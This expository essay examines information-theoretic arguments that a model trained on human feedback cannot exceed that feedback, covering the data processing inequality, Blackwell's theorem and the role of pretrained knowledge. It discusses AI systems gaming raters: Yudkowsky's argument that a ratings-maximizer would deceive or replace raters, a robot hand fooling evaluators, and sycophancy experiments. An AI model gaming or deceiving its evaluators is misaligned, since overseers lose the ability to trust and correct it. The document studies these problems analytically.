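# Can a Learner Exceed Its Feedback? Information-Theoretic Impossibility Arguments in AI Alignment and Their Independence Assumptions

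## The claim that a learner cannot be better than its feedback

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Developers rely heavily on human feedback for this. People label, rate or compare a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to fit their judgments. People make mistakes, and a number of writers have argued that a system that learns from flawed feedback can never have more information about the right answer, or about what people want, than the feedback conveys.

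Suppose a company hires raters to judge whether summaries of medical articles are accurate. Half the summaries are accurate, and the raters answer yes or no correctly 80% of the time for both accurate and inaccurate summaries. The company trains a model on their answers. Someone on the team concludes that the model will be right at most 80% of the time, because a bigger network or longer training can't add facts about the articles that the labels lack. This reasoning seems straightforward and draws on real theorems.

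The best-known form of such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a pretrained model, typically a language model trained to predict large amounts of text. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which people pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r, such that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An optimization algorithm then changes the original model so that its outputs score higher. Because the labels cost money and vary in quality, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats choosing which comparisons to buy, and from which annotators, as a problem in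 experimental design.

The claim can be stated exactly using four variables. The target, Y*, is what the learner ought to get right, such as the true answer or what people want. The feedback, S, consists of the labels, ratings or comparisons. Prior knowledge, W, is everything the learner has before receiving feedback, especially what pretraining left in its weights. The trained model, Θ, is the set of parameters that training produces.

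### How much one label carries

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), Sudan and Kim (2006), in *Transmission of Information*, give the formula

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has about 0.72, because its result is easier to guess. The entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probabilities p and 1 − p is usually written h(p).

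Mutual information is the average amount by which observing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines it as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after observing Y. It is never negative, and it is symmetric, so X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X.

In the medical summary example, a summary is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate before anyone rates it, so H(Y*) = 1 bit. After the rater answers yes, the summary is accurate with probability 0.8, which leaves h(0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A no leaves the same amount. One label therefore carries 1 − h(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits. Random guessing would be right half the time and carry no information, so a rater who is right 80% of the time provides less information than that accuracy may suggest.

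Comparisons between outputs provide an amount of information of the same order. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts RLHF feedback at about one to two bits per comparison. A simple choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so anything above that requires ties or graded answers. Any unreliability in the rater lowers the figure.

A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once C is known, learning A provides no further information about B. In symbols, I(A;B|C) = 0, where the conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) equals H(A|C) − H(A|B,C). Suppose a clerk copies the raters' answers into a file without reading the articles. The file is related to the truth, but it adds no information about the truth for someone who already has the raters' answers, so the file and the truth are independent given those answers.

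Conditioning can also create a dependence. Tulsiani's example uses two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they differ. The coins are independent, so their mutual information is zero. Given the third variable, each coin determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is one bit.

### The data processing inequality

Three variables form a Markov chain, written Y* → S → Θ, when Y* and Θ are independent given S. The arrows suggest a story in which the truth shapes the labels, the labels shape the model, and the truth has no other way in. For every such chain the data processing inequality holds:

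I(Y*;Θ) ≤ I(Y*;S).

The proof takes a few lines. It uses the chain rule for mutual information, by which the information that S and Θ jointly give about Y* equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds to it. Taking S first and then Θ first gives two expressions for the same quantity:

I(Y*;S,Θ) = I(Y*;S) + I(Y*;Θ|S)

I(Y*;S,Θ) = I(Y*;Θ) + I(Y*;S|Θ)

Conditional independence makes I(Y*;Θ|S) zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then leaves

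I(Y*;S) = I(Y*;Θ) + I(Y*;S|Θ),

and since the last term cannot be negative, the inequality follows. That last term is the information about the target that was in the labels and that training lost. Sometimes it is zero. Someone who wants to know a coin's bias and writes down only the number of heads, throwing away the order of the tosses, has lost nothing.

The clerk example illustrates the inequality numerically. If a better team of raters is right 90% of the time, each label carries about 0.53 bits. If the clerk then mistypes one label in eight at random, the labels in the file are right 80% of the time (0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8) and carry 0.28 bits each. Processing the file alone cannot restore the lost quarter of a bit per label.

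### Blackwell's theorem

Mutual information is an average over everything one might be uncertain about, and a particular decision may depend on only a small part of it. The statistician David Blackwell compared signals by their use in decisions. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls signal A more informative than signal B if, whatever actions are available and whatever losses they bring, every pattern of expected losses attainable with B is also attainable with A. The paper also gives a condition that does not mention decisions, which is that some randomizing device that receives only A can turn it into a signal with the same distribution as B in every state of the world. When this condition holds, later writers call B a garbling of A. The clerk is such a device, because the typing errors do not depend on the truth.

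Blackwell proved in 1951 that a garbled signal is never more informative than the original. In the example, whoever holds the 90% labels can flip one in eight at random and then act exactly as a reader of the clerk's file would, so holding the originals is never a disadvantage. It is harder to prove the converse, that if A is at least as useful as B in every decision, then B must be a garbling of A. Blackwell's first paper proved this only for two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the general equivalence and removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

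In the modern statement by Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, three conditions are equivalent:

- B is a garbling of A.
- Every strategy that is feasible with B is feasible with A.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior beliefs and any loss function, does at least as well with A as with B.

The theorem guarantees only that a decision-maker can do at least as well with the original signal as with a garbling of it. Paxton also writes that an AI whose world model is a garbling of reality will decide suboptimally for any objective. This is too strong, because a garbled signal may still contain all the information a given decision needs. The ranking is also only partial, because for many pairs of signals neither is a garbling of the other, and different decision-makers will prefer different ones.

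Blackwell also proved a result in the 1951 paper about people who have a second source of information. If A can be garbled into B, and a third signal is independent of both A and B in each state of the world, then A together with the third signal can be garbled into B together with the third signal.

### From regular errors to narrow channels

The best-known early version of the claim uses neither theorem. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In item 20, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A learner can pick up regular errors like any other pattern, so the best predictor of human ratings also predicts the raters' mistakes and correctly forecasts high scores for the outputs that trigger them.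 Yudkowsky argues that a system that perfectly learned and then perfectly maximized such ratings would kill the people who gave them.

In item 18, Yudkowsky adds that a reward signal is not a reliable ground truth, because deceiving or replacing the raters also produces high reward. When a system holds a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief, but he sees no comparable correction for a system that has acquired the wrong goal.

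Readers have found item 20 hard to interpret. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be a catastrophe. Wentworth replies that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests the data are nearly right. He argues that an approximate reward model would be good enough if it were approximately right everywhere, but that in many situations human ratings are far from what people want. One of the milder examples is a day at a theme park, where visitors spend 95% of their time in queues but the queues make up perhaps 30% of what they remember. Ratings collected that evening will be too high in the same way for most visitors.

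Wentworth expects a capable model to form a roughly human concept of happiness without any labels. But he worries that training on ratings would direct the model toward the rating process instead of toward what people meant to rate.

The papers of 2025 and 2026 shifted the concern from the direction of the feedback to the amount of information it carries. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models the rater as a communication channel with two stages. The rater first compresses what people want into an inner judgment, then expresses that judgment in words or clicks. By the data processing inequality, the recorded answer can carry no more information about what people want than the narrower stage lets through. Cao concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* uses the same inequality to argue that "post-processing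 cannot improve alignment". Its formula for RLHF predicts scaling but gives no numerical value, because nobody knows the relevant quantities for large language models.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the feedback channel as a rater with limited attention. The standard statistical model instead treats each comparison as a noisy but direct measurement of one hidden reward, so a comparison is hard only when the two outputs are close in merit. For a rater with limited attention, a comparison can also be hard because seeing the difference, however large, takes careful reasoning about facts, safety or distant consequences. For example, an output may satisfy the literal request but violate its intent. The limited-attention model fits Yudkowsky's remark rather well, since errors caused by limited attention will concentrate on particular kinds of questions.

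*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) states the whole argument most plainly. It applies the data processing inequality to the chain Y* → S → Θ. The paper holds that even with unlimited capacity, endless data and ideal optimization, a learner "cannot recover information that never passes through this ...". The channel includes demonstrations and curated text as well as labels and rankings.

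### The argument in numbered steps

Stripped of the differences between authors, the argument runs as follows.

1. The feedback is an imperfect report of the target: I(Y*;S) is smaller than H(Y*).
2. **The trained model depends on the target only through the feedback: Y* and Θ are independent given S.** (The independence premise.)
3. By the data processing inequality, the trained model therefore contains no more information about the target than the feedback does: I(Y*;Θ) ≤ I(Y*;S).
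4. Any given level of accuracy about the target requires some minimum amount of information about it.
5. So the feedback sets a ceiling on the model's accuracy, and no larger network, longer training run or better algorithm can raise it.

For the medical summaries, Fano's inequality gives step 4. If the target is yes or no, and a guess depends on it only through S, then the guess's error rate e satisfies h(e) ≥ H(Y*|S). One label leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and h(e) is at least 0.72 only when e is between 0.2 and 0.8. So the guess is right at most 80% of the time, the same figure the team member reached without mathematics. Rodriguez Dominguez uses rate-distortion theory for the same step, which gives the smallest number of bits needed for a given average error.

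Blackwell's theorem leads to a similar conclusion without steps 3 and 4. Under the independence premise, training is a randomizing device whose only input relevant to the target is S, so Θ is a garbling of S. For any decision, someone would then do at least as well using the raters' labels as using the model.

Both routes need premise 2, but authors introduce it in different ways. Rodriguez Dominguez states it as an assumption that all information about Y* available during training flows through the human channel. Cao builds it into the definition of the learner by making the output a function of the feedback and the publicly observable context. In practice, training computes Θ from the feedback S, the prior knowledge W and the algorithm's random numbers. The random numbers are unrelated to the medical articles, so the premise holds if W is also independent of the target given the feedback.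 This means that nothing the model absorbed in pretraining gives further information about whether a summary is accurate once the raters' answer is known.

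## What the bound becomes when the learner already knows something

The chain Y* → S → Θ leaves out prior knowledge, although training computes Θ from W as well as from the labels. The repair is small. Given S and W together, only the algorithm's random numbers can still affect Θ, so the chain becomes Y* → (S,W) → Θ, and the data processing inequality gives

I(Y*;Θ) ≤ I(Y*;S,W) = I(Y*;W) + I(Y*;S|W).

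The equality is the chain rule. I(Y*;W) is the information the learner had about the target before feedback, and I(Y*;S|W) is the information the feedback adds to this. The bound holds however W, S and Y* are related, as long as training has no other input.

Taking the two sources in the other order shows when the original bound is right:

I(Y*;S,W) = I(Y*;S) + I(Y*;W|S).

I(Y*;S) is the old ceiling, so the old ceiling is too low by exactly I(Y*;W|S). The two ceilings coincide if and only if **prior knowledge adds nothing about the target once the feedback is known: I(Y*;W|S) = 0.**

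A network with random initial weights meets this condition. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of what unlabelled data can contribute, gives a classic example of another learner that does. Each input is drawn first and then labelled by a rule that has no connection with which inputs are common, so a learner that has seen a million unlabelled inputs still knows nothing about the rule. But the condition is hard to believe for a language model trained on medical textbooks. It would mean that once a rater who is right 80% of the time says yes, nothing in those textbooks helps to predict whether the summary is accurate.

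Some recent papers include prior knowledge in the ceiling. *Interaction Scaling* (2026), which concerns models that revise their own work, bounds the information about the correct output by what the model's weights and the prompt contain together. Rodriguez Dominguez also writes out the chain rule for additional signals and notes that it requires no independence assumption. The error floor in that paper therefore depends on the independence premise, which is that no signal carries "additional independent information" about the target. "Independent" is a little misleading here, because a signal can be strongly correlated with the labels and still raise the ceiling if it adds information about the target that the labels lack.

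### Redundancy and synergy

Adding I(Y*;W) and I(Y*;S) is usually wrong, because the same label can provide less or more information to a learner with prior knowledge than to one without.

Suppose the pretrained model can already judge the medical summaries with 80% accuracy, and its errors are independent of the rater's. The model's judgment and the rater's label each carry 0.28 bits. Together they carry 0.46 bits, well above the 0.28 that the original bound would allow. But because the two overlap, the label adds only 0.18 bits, rather than the 0.28 it would give a learner that knew nothing. Information theorists call this overlap "redundancy". In the extreme case, a model that can predict the rater's answer exactly gains nothing from it.

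The opposite can also happen. Suppose the company printed two versions of its rating form. On half of the forms "1" means accurate, and on the other half it means inaccurate. The file of answers doesn't record which form each rater had. Suppose also that the pretrained model knows nothing about medicine but has learned from the company's archive who received which form. Neither this knowledge nor the file alone gives any information about whether a summary is accurate, so the original bound is zero. But a learner with both can decode every answer. It gets one bit per summary if the raters are always right, and 0.28 bits if they are right 80% of the time.

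This is the exclusive-or, the same pattern as in Tulsiani's two coins and the record of whether they differ. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) calls it the canonical example of synergy, in which two sources together carry information that neither carries alone. For the alignment argument, it matters that the useful prior knowledge was about the raters. Someone who checked only that W was unrelated to the target would have missed it, because the argument requires W to be independent of the target given the feedback.

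The difference I(Y*;S|W) − I(Y*;S) measures the net effect. It is −0.10 bits for the model with its own medical opinion and +1 bit for the two forms with perfect raters. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) criticizes this kind of measure for mixing redundancy with synergy. For example, a target might consist of two bits. Both sources reveal the first, and the second is the exclusive-or of two other bits, one held by each source. The difference is then zero because the redundancy and synergy cancel. The paper instead splits the information into nonnegative parts. The ceiling on the trained model depends only on the total information, but the split matters to anyone deciding what feedback to buy.

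### Two groups and a hundred poor labels

An extreme example shows how far apart the two ceilings can be. Suppose a learner faces 1,000 yes/no questions and every pattern of answers is equally likely before any learning, so the answer sheet contains 1,000 bits. A pretrained model has correctly separated the questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no, but it has no information about which group is which. Raters then label 100 of the questions. Each label has a 60% chance of being right, and the errors are independent.

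A label that is 60% accurate carries 1 − h(0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits, so the hundred labels carry at most 2.9 bits. A learner with no other information can copy the labels and guess the remaining 900 answers, getting about 510 of the 1,000 right.

The pretrained model only has to choose between two answer sheets. Each label is a vote for one of them: a yes on a group A question or a no on a group B question supports "A is yes". Each vote is right with probability 60%, and the majority of 100 such votes is right with probability about 98%, if ties are broken by a coin toss. The chosen sheet answers all 1,000 questions, including the 900 unlabelled ones.

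| What the learner has | Information about the 1,000 answers | Expected right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 2.9 bits | 510 |
| Sorting only | 999 bits | 500 |
| Both | 999.9 bits | 978 |

The labels give the pretrained model fewer bits than they give the ignorant learner, about 0.92 instead of 2.9, because the model was missing only one bit. But they increase its number of right answers far more. Without the labels, the model's sorting supplies 999 bits but does no better than guessing on average, because the model would have to choose at random between an entirely right set of answers and an entirely wrong one.

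One can also treat the pretrained model as fixed and leave W out of the notation. The inequality then looks like the original, with the labels as the only source of information, and it still holds. But it now limits only what the model learns on top of the sorting, so one has to compare it with the one bit that is still missing. The mistake is to compare this ceiling with the 1,000 bits of uncertainty from the version in which the learner knows nothing.

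*Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* recounts a 1995 result by Castelli and Cover for this situation. Unlimited unlabelled data reveal two overlapping populations, and the labels are needed only to tell which is which. The excess error then falls exponentially with the number of labels, n, instead of at the usual rate, proportional to 1/√n. In the example above, 100 labels leave about a 2% chance of choosing the wrong group, and 200 leave about 0.2%. *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition* (Castelli and Cover, 1996) shows that when a learner knows the two populations but not which is which, it cannot construct a classification rule without labelled samples, and these are exponentially more valuable than unlabelled ones.

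The result depends on assumptions that a real project would have to check. If the model has put 100 of the 1,000 questions in the wrong group, the labels still pick the better answer sheet about 95% of the time, but that sheet has 100 errors, which more such votes can't remove. If all the raters copied one person's opinion about which group is yes, the hundred votes count as one and the chance of success falls to 60%. If raters are right only 40% of the time on this kind of question, the same procedure chooses the wrong group with probability 98% and gets every answer wrong. According to the survey, one usually can't verify from the data whether the groups match the classes.

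### Teaching a concept and pointing to one

In the two-group example, the model can already tell the groups apart, so the feedback only has to indicate which group people call yes. Teaching the model the distinction itself would take up to 1,000 bits for 1,000 unrelated questions.

Pointing to one of N equally plausible candidates takes log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two candidates, about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million. If the learner gives the right candidate a prior probability p, pointing to it takes log₂(1/p) bits. A learner with no useful prior knowledge has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally plausible answer sheets to choose from, so teaching it the right one takes 1,000 bits.

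A learner needs more labels when they are poor, but not prohibitively many. Choosing reliably among a million candidates takes at least about 690 labels at 0.029 bits each, and at least 72 at 0.28 bits each. These are minimums for well-chosen questions. A question on which all the candidates agree doesn't help separate them, however good the rater is.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this form while explaining how models can sometimes improve without labels. It considers a learner that balances its fit to the labels against the number of bits needed to describe its answers under a pretrained model's probabilities. The lower bound on the learner's accuracy rises as the correct answers take fewer bits to describe. With 100 correct labels and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees at least 61% accuracy when the correct answers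 take one bit to describe, and nothing when they take 1,000. The bound is loose, since a single correct label is enough to identify the correct answers in the two-group example. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing supervision to the pretrained model, and their guarantee depends on how well that model fits the process that generates the right answers.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the difference between teaching a capability and eliciting one the model already has. They record how many bits it takes to encode each training label using the model's prediction just before it trains on that label. They then subtract the number of bits it would take to encode the labels of the same number of new examples using the finished model. The remainder is the information applicable to new cases that training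 has moved from the labels into the model. For random labels, it is zero in expectation, no matter how much the model memorizes.

By this measure, eliciting a capability takes little information, and each further example contributes less than the one before. When a model has to learn something new, the contribution per example can rise at first, because the early examples cover only some of the necessary parts. Donoway and colleagues also found that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information it required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence for the role of W, because they changed the model's prior knowledge deliberately. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, finds that a few bits in a single example can often elicit a large part of a model's maximum performance.

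Donoway and colleagues overstate their case when they suggest that a yes-or-no label can have many bits of mutual information with the rule behind it. Such a label can provide at most one bit on average, and their own formal proposition is consistent with this limit. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely candidate rules and only one of them answers yes to a certain question. A yes would identify the rule, which removes 10 bits of uncertainty, but the chance of a yes is only 1 in 1,024. A no eliminates just one candidate, so the average over both outcomes is about 0.011 bits. A worked example in prose can carry much more information because it contains many words.

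Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied how short the pointer can be for a real model. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, they looked for the shortest program that brings a pretrained model to a given score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or weight changes, and they used the model itself to compress the text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their three pretrained models initially solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. By comparison, the pretraining data for such models runs to terabytes.

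They also ran the comparison that the corrected bound requires. The best GSM8K result from any of their adaptation methods was 1.1% with a randomly initialized version of the smaller Olmo 3 7B and 67.6% with the pretrained version.

Other experiments limit how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), reinforcement learning on 13 parameters (26 bytes, or 208 bits) brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. However, that model had already been instruction-tuned, so earlier training had done part of the elicitation.

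These figures show that short pointers exist, but not whether raters can supply them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the search that found it, which may have used much more information. The last few points of accuracy can also require a large program. SmolLM3, the smallest of their models, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes.

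Mathematics problems also have answers that one can check. When the target is what people want, the model may contain both the concept "what people want" and the concept "what raters approve of", and the two will agree on most questions. This is Wentworth's worry about training on ratings, put in terms of pointing. Wherever the two concepts differ, the labels match the second by definition. The pointer may therefore require little information and still pick out the wrong concept, and more labels of the same kind will only make that choice more certain.

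### The reply from the whole corpus

Defenders of the original argument can answer that W did not come from nowhere. People wrote the pretraining text, and the model's prior knowledge is a compressed version of it. Let C be the entire corpus. If pretraining computes W from C, then the same theorem gives

I(Y*;Θ) ≤ I(Y*;S,C),

and the human ceiling is back, with everything that people have written in place of a few raters' labels.

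Nottingham makes a similar point in a blog post about supposed counterexamples to the data processing inequality. In one, numbers are drawn from a distribution with an unknown mean, and subtracting the true mean from each makes them more useful to a Bayesian reasoner. But the reasoner did not know the true mean, so whoever chose the subtraction supplied that information. Nottingham argues that the same is true of learned representations. The function that processes the data was learned, almost certainly from far more data than it is later applied to, and that training data has to be counted too. Rodriguez Dominguez in effect builds this reply into the definitions by counting curated text as human supervision.

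The reply is correct. Learning the two groups required 999 bits of information, and pretraining supplied them. Strictly, C should also include any information the engineers built into the architecture and the training algorithm.

But the reply no longer supports the interesting claim from the first example, that the model could not be better than the company's raters. The new inequality compares the model with the pooled record of millions of people, most of whom never rated its answers. Pooling alone can greatly improve accuracy. If 1,000 independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time about the same yes/no question, their majority will be wrong less than once in a billion times. A model can also combine facts that different people know, such as a drug's side effects from one source and a trial's results from another, even if no single rater has read both.

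The corpus also contains much that isn't opinion, such as clinical measurements, instrument readings and the output of computer programs. Even when a person typed in a thermometer reading, the information came from the world rather than from that person's judgment. The errors in such records need not resemble those of a rater judging a summary.

The argument's first premise also needs a new defence. The uncertainty left by one label from an 80% rater was easy to calculate (0.72 bits). Nobody has a comparable figure for how much uncertainty remains about medical facts, or about what people want, given everything people have written. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improving models, describes the data processing inequality as a theorem about random variables "under a specified joint distribution".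 No one has specified that distribution for the whole corpus. The bound exists, but it may be far above the performance of any human expert, and for some questions it may allow a perfect answer.

Training still can't produce information about the outside world that none of its inputs contain. If every author who wrote on a subject made the same mistake, and nothing else in the record bears on it, no training method will recover the truth from that record. Correcting the mistake requires a new observation. *Interaction Scaling* gives the example of a model that runs the program it has written and receives the test results, which can contain information about the correct program that was in neither the weights nor the prompt.

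The rule also applies to what individual people want. A model may learn a lot from a corpus about the kinds of preferences patients have. That leaves fewer candidates, so the model needs fewer answers from a particular patient to identify theirs. But if a patient has never expressed a wish and nothing else about them reveals it, someone still has to ask them.

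## When a noisier signal is worth more than a cleaner one

By Blackwell's theorem, a signal is at least as useful as any garbling of it when each is received alone. A learner with prior knowledge combines each label with what it already knows, and this can make the noisier of two sets of labels more useful.

Suppose the target is a fair bit, such as whether a summary is accurate. Signal A is wrong 10% of the time and signal B 20% of the time, and their errors are independent of the bit and of each other. Flipping one in eight of A's readings at random produces a signal that is wrong 20% of the time, just like B. B therefore has the same distribution as a garbled A, so A ranks as more informative.

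Now the learner also gets a list of the cases where B is wrong. The list alone contains no information about the bit, because B is wrong equally often for both values. But a learner with B and the list can flip B wherever it is wrong and recover the bit every time. A learner with A and the list is still wrong 10% of the time, because A's errors are unrelated to B's.

| What the learner has | Correct with A | Correct with B |
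| --- | --- | --- |
| The signal alone | 90% | 80% |
| The signal and the list of B's errors | 90% | 100% |

This doesn't contradict Blackwell, who proved that the ranking survives a third signal only for the case where that signal is independent of both A and B in each state of the world. The list doesn't meet that condition, because anyone who knows the bit and the list also knows B. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) shows that adding the same independent source to each of two signals can make one at least as good as the other for every decision, even if the two can't be ranked on their own.

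### The missing condition

Write S_A and S_B for the two signals and W for the learner's other knowledge. A is at least as good as B for this learner if **the noise that turns A into B is independent of the target and of everything else the learner knows, given A**. In symbols, I(S_B;Y*,W|S_A) = 0. Then S_B adds nothing about the target for someone who already has S_A and W, and so

I(Y*;S_B,W) ≤ I(Y*;S_A,S_B,W) = I(Y*;S_A,W).

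In the example above, B had the right distribution, but nobody made it by garbling A. The condition can fail even when someone does garble the original, as the clerk did with the labels. Suppose an auditor who knows the truth lists the wrong entries in the clerk's file. The file and the list together give every answer. The list is less useful with the original labels, which are wrong 44% of the time where the auditor flagged the clerk's entry and less than 2% of the time elsewhere. Since an original label is more likely right than wrong in both cases, the best guess is always to follow it, and 10% of the guesses are still wrong.

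### Signals that are better whatever else one knows

*Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) describes what a Blackwell ranking guarantees. If source A ranks above source B, one can always construct two sources, each with the same relation to the target as the original, so that observing the better one means observing the worse one plus something extra. The actual sources need not be related this way. The guarantee also applies only to pairs. For some larger collections of signals, no construction makes every better-informed person know everything that less informed people know.

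Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, then asked when one signal is more valuable than another no matter what decision a person faces or what other signals they have. Under their condition, called "reveal-or-refine", every realization of the better signal must either reveal the true state or determine what the other signal would have been. In the example, A fails this test because a yes from A leaves both the bit and B's reading uncertain.

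The condition is demanding, which matters when buying feedback. Adding specialists' labels to crowd workers' labels meets it, but replacing the crowd's labels with specialists' labels that are right 95% of the time doesn't, because the model may have information that makes the crowd's labels more useful.

Feedback usually arrives in batches, and the order can matter. Whitmeyer and Williams (2026), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, extend the result to signals that arrive over time and find that reveal-or-refine must hold in every period. This is necessary because, if the condition fails in one period, there is a decision problem in which only that period's action matters.

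They also adapt an example in which someone prefers to see the less accurate of two tests first. One test is right 75% of the time and the other two-thirds of the time, and waiting for the second result costs money. The person chooses the riskier action only if both results are favourable, so they don't need the second result if the first is unfavourable. The more accurate test is favourable 65% of the time and the less accurate one 60% of the time. The final decision is the same in either order, but the person pays for the wait less often if the less accurate test comes first.

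### Complementary signals

B and the list of its errors are what economists call complements. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, use this term for two signals if, in every decision problem, each is worth at least as much when the other is available as when it isn't. Writing V for the best expected payoff, the condition is

V₁₂ − V₂ ≥ V₁ − V₀,

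where V₁₂ is the payoff with both signals and V₀ the payoff with neither. One of their examples is an encrypted message and its code, which has the same structure as the two rating forms in the previous section. Another is a weather forecast and information about the forecaster's qualifications. Knowing that the forecaster is competent doesn't help to predict tomorrow's weather, but it does help someone who has the forecast decide how far to trust it.

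Knowing how carefully a rater worked can help in the same way. Suppose raters read 60% of the summaries carefully and judge them correctly, but skim the other 40% and answer at random. They are right 80% of the time. A log of which summaries they skimmed raises the information per label from 0.28 to 0.6 bits, which is more than the 0.53 bits in a label that is 90% accurate. If the model has to guess every answer, the log doesn't help, and the 90% labels are better. But if the company can send 40% of the summaries to an infallible specialist, the 80% labels with the log are better, because the company can send exactly the skimmed summaries and leave no errors. With the 90% labels, it would have to choose summaries at random, and 6% of the final answers would be wrong.

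*Selling Supplemental Information* (Skënderaj, 2025) puts a dollar value on such data in an example where a monopolist sells concert tickets to students, who will pay $50, and professionals, who will pay $100. The only married customers are students who live in houses and professionals who live in apartments. Data on marital status are worth nothing to a seller who has no other data, because the best price is $100 whether or not a customer is married. They are worth $11.60 per customer to a seller who already knows who lives in a house, because the two datasets together identify every student.

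Research on this subject can make its own independence assumptions. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove that observing one source can reduce the value of another only if the first can change the decision by itself. They state that the theorem holds for arbitrarily correlated sources. But their measure of interaction calculates the second source's value as though the first affected only beliefs about the target, and they note that it captures the real interaction when the sources are independent given the state. For B and the list of its errors, the measure is zero, although the list raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. The theorem's conclusion is still correct here, for a simpler reason. The list alone never changes a decision, so it is worth nothing alone, and its value to someone who has B can't be negative.

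### Raters whose mistakes are predictable

Yudkowsky complained that a learner picks up human raters' regular errors along with the target. But regular errors are much better than random ones for a learner that already knows their pattern. Suppose raters of medical summaries misjudge every summary that reports a relative risk, and that these are a fifth of the total, so the labels are 80% accurate. A model that knows the pattern can reverse the wrong labels and recover every answer, whereas random errors at the same rate would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each. If the pattern is one of 1,000 equally plausible ones, specifying it takes about 10 bits, which is enough to correct 200,000 labels in a file of a million.

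In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for pointing this out and a reward of s for agreeing, with s ranging from 0.5 to 1.5. If s is spread evenly over that range, the two replies earn the same on average, so the reward alone does not favor correcting the user. In the main condition, each prompt also described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a setting the model had never seen.

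The model then judged 73.8% of the answers correctly, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without descriptions and 48.4% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The shuffled result rules out the extra text alone as the cause, so the gain came from knowing which rewards to trust. The gain was unreliable, though, as three of the nine runs kept the original model's habit of agreeing with the user. In a second experiment, on politically slanted articles, descriptions of the slant raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the descriptions undid only part of the damage from the biased data.

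Knowing which of a rater's judgments are wrong is much more useful than knowing its overall error rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses an automatic evaluator that judges from the final screenshot whether an agent has completed its task. The researchers estimate the evaluator's false-positive and false-negative rates on held-out examples, separately for each operating system, and use them to correct the rewards. The textbook correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the reported result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates. This makes the reward right on average, but it can't identify which reported successes were false.

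### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop a theory for interpreting feedback from evaluators who misunderstand what an AI system did. Their opening example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people watching a video believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. Someone who knew what these evaluators believed could attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

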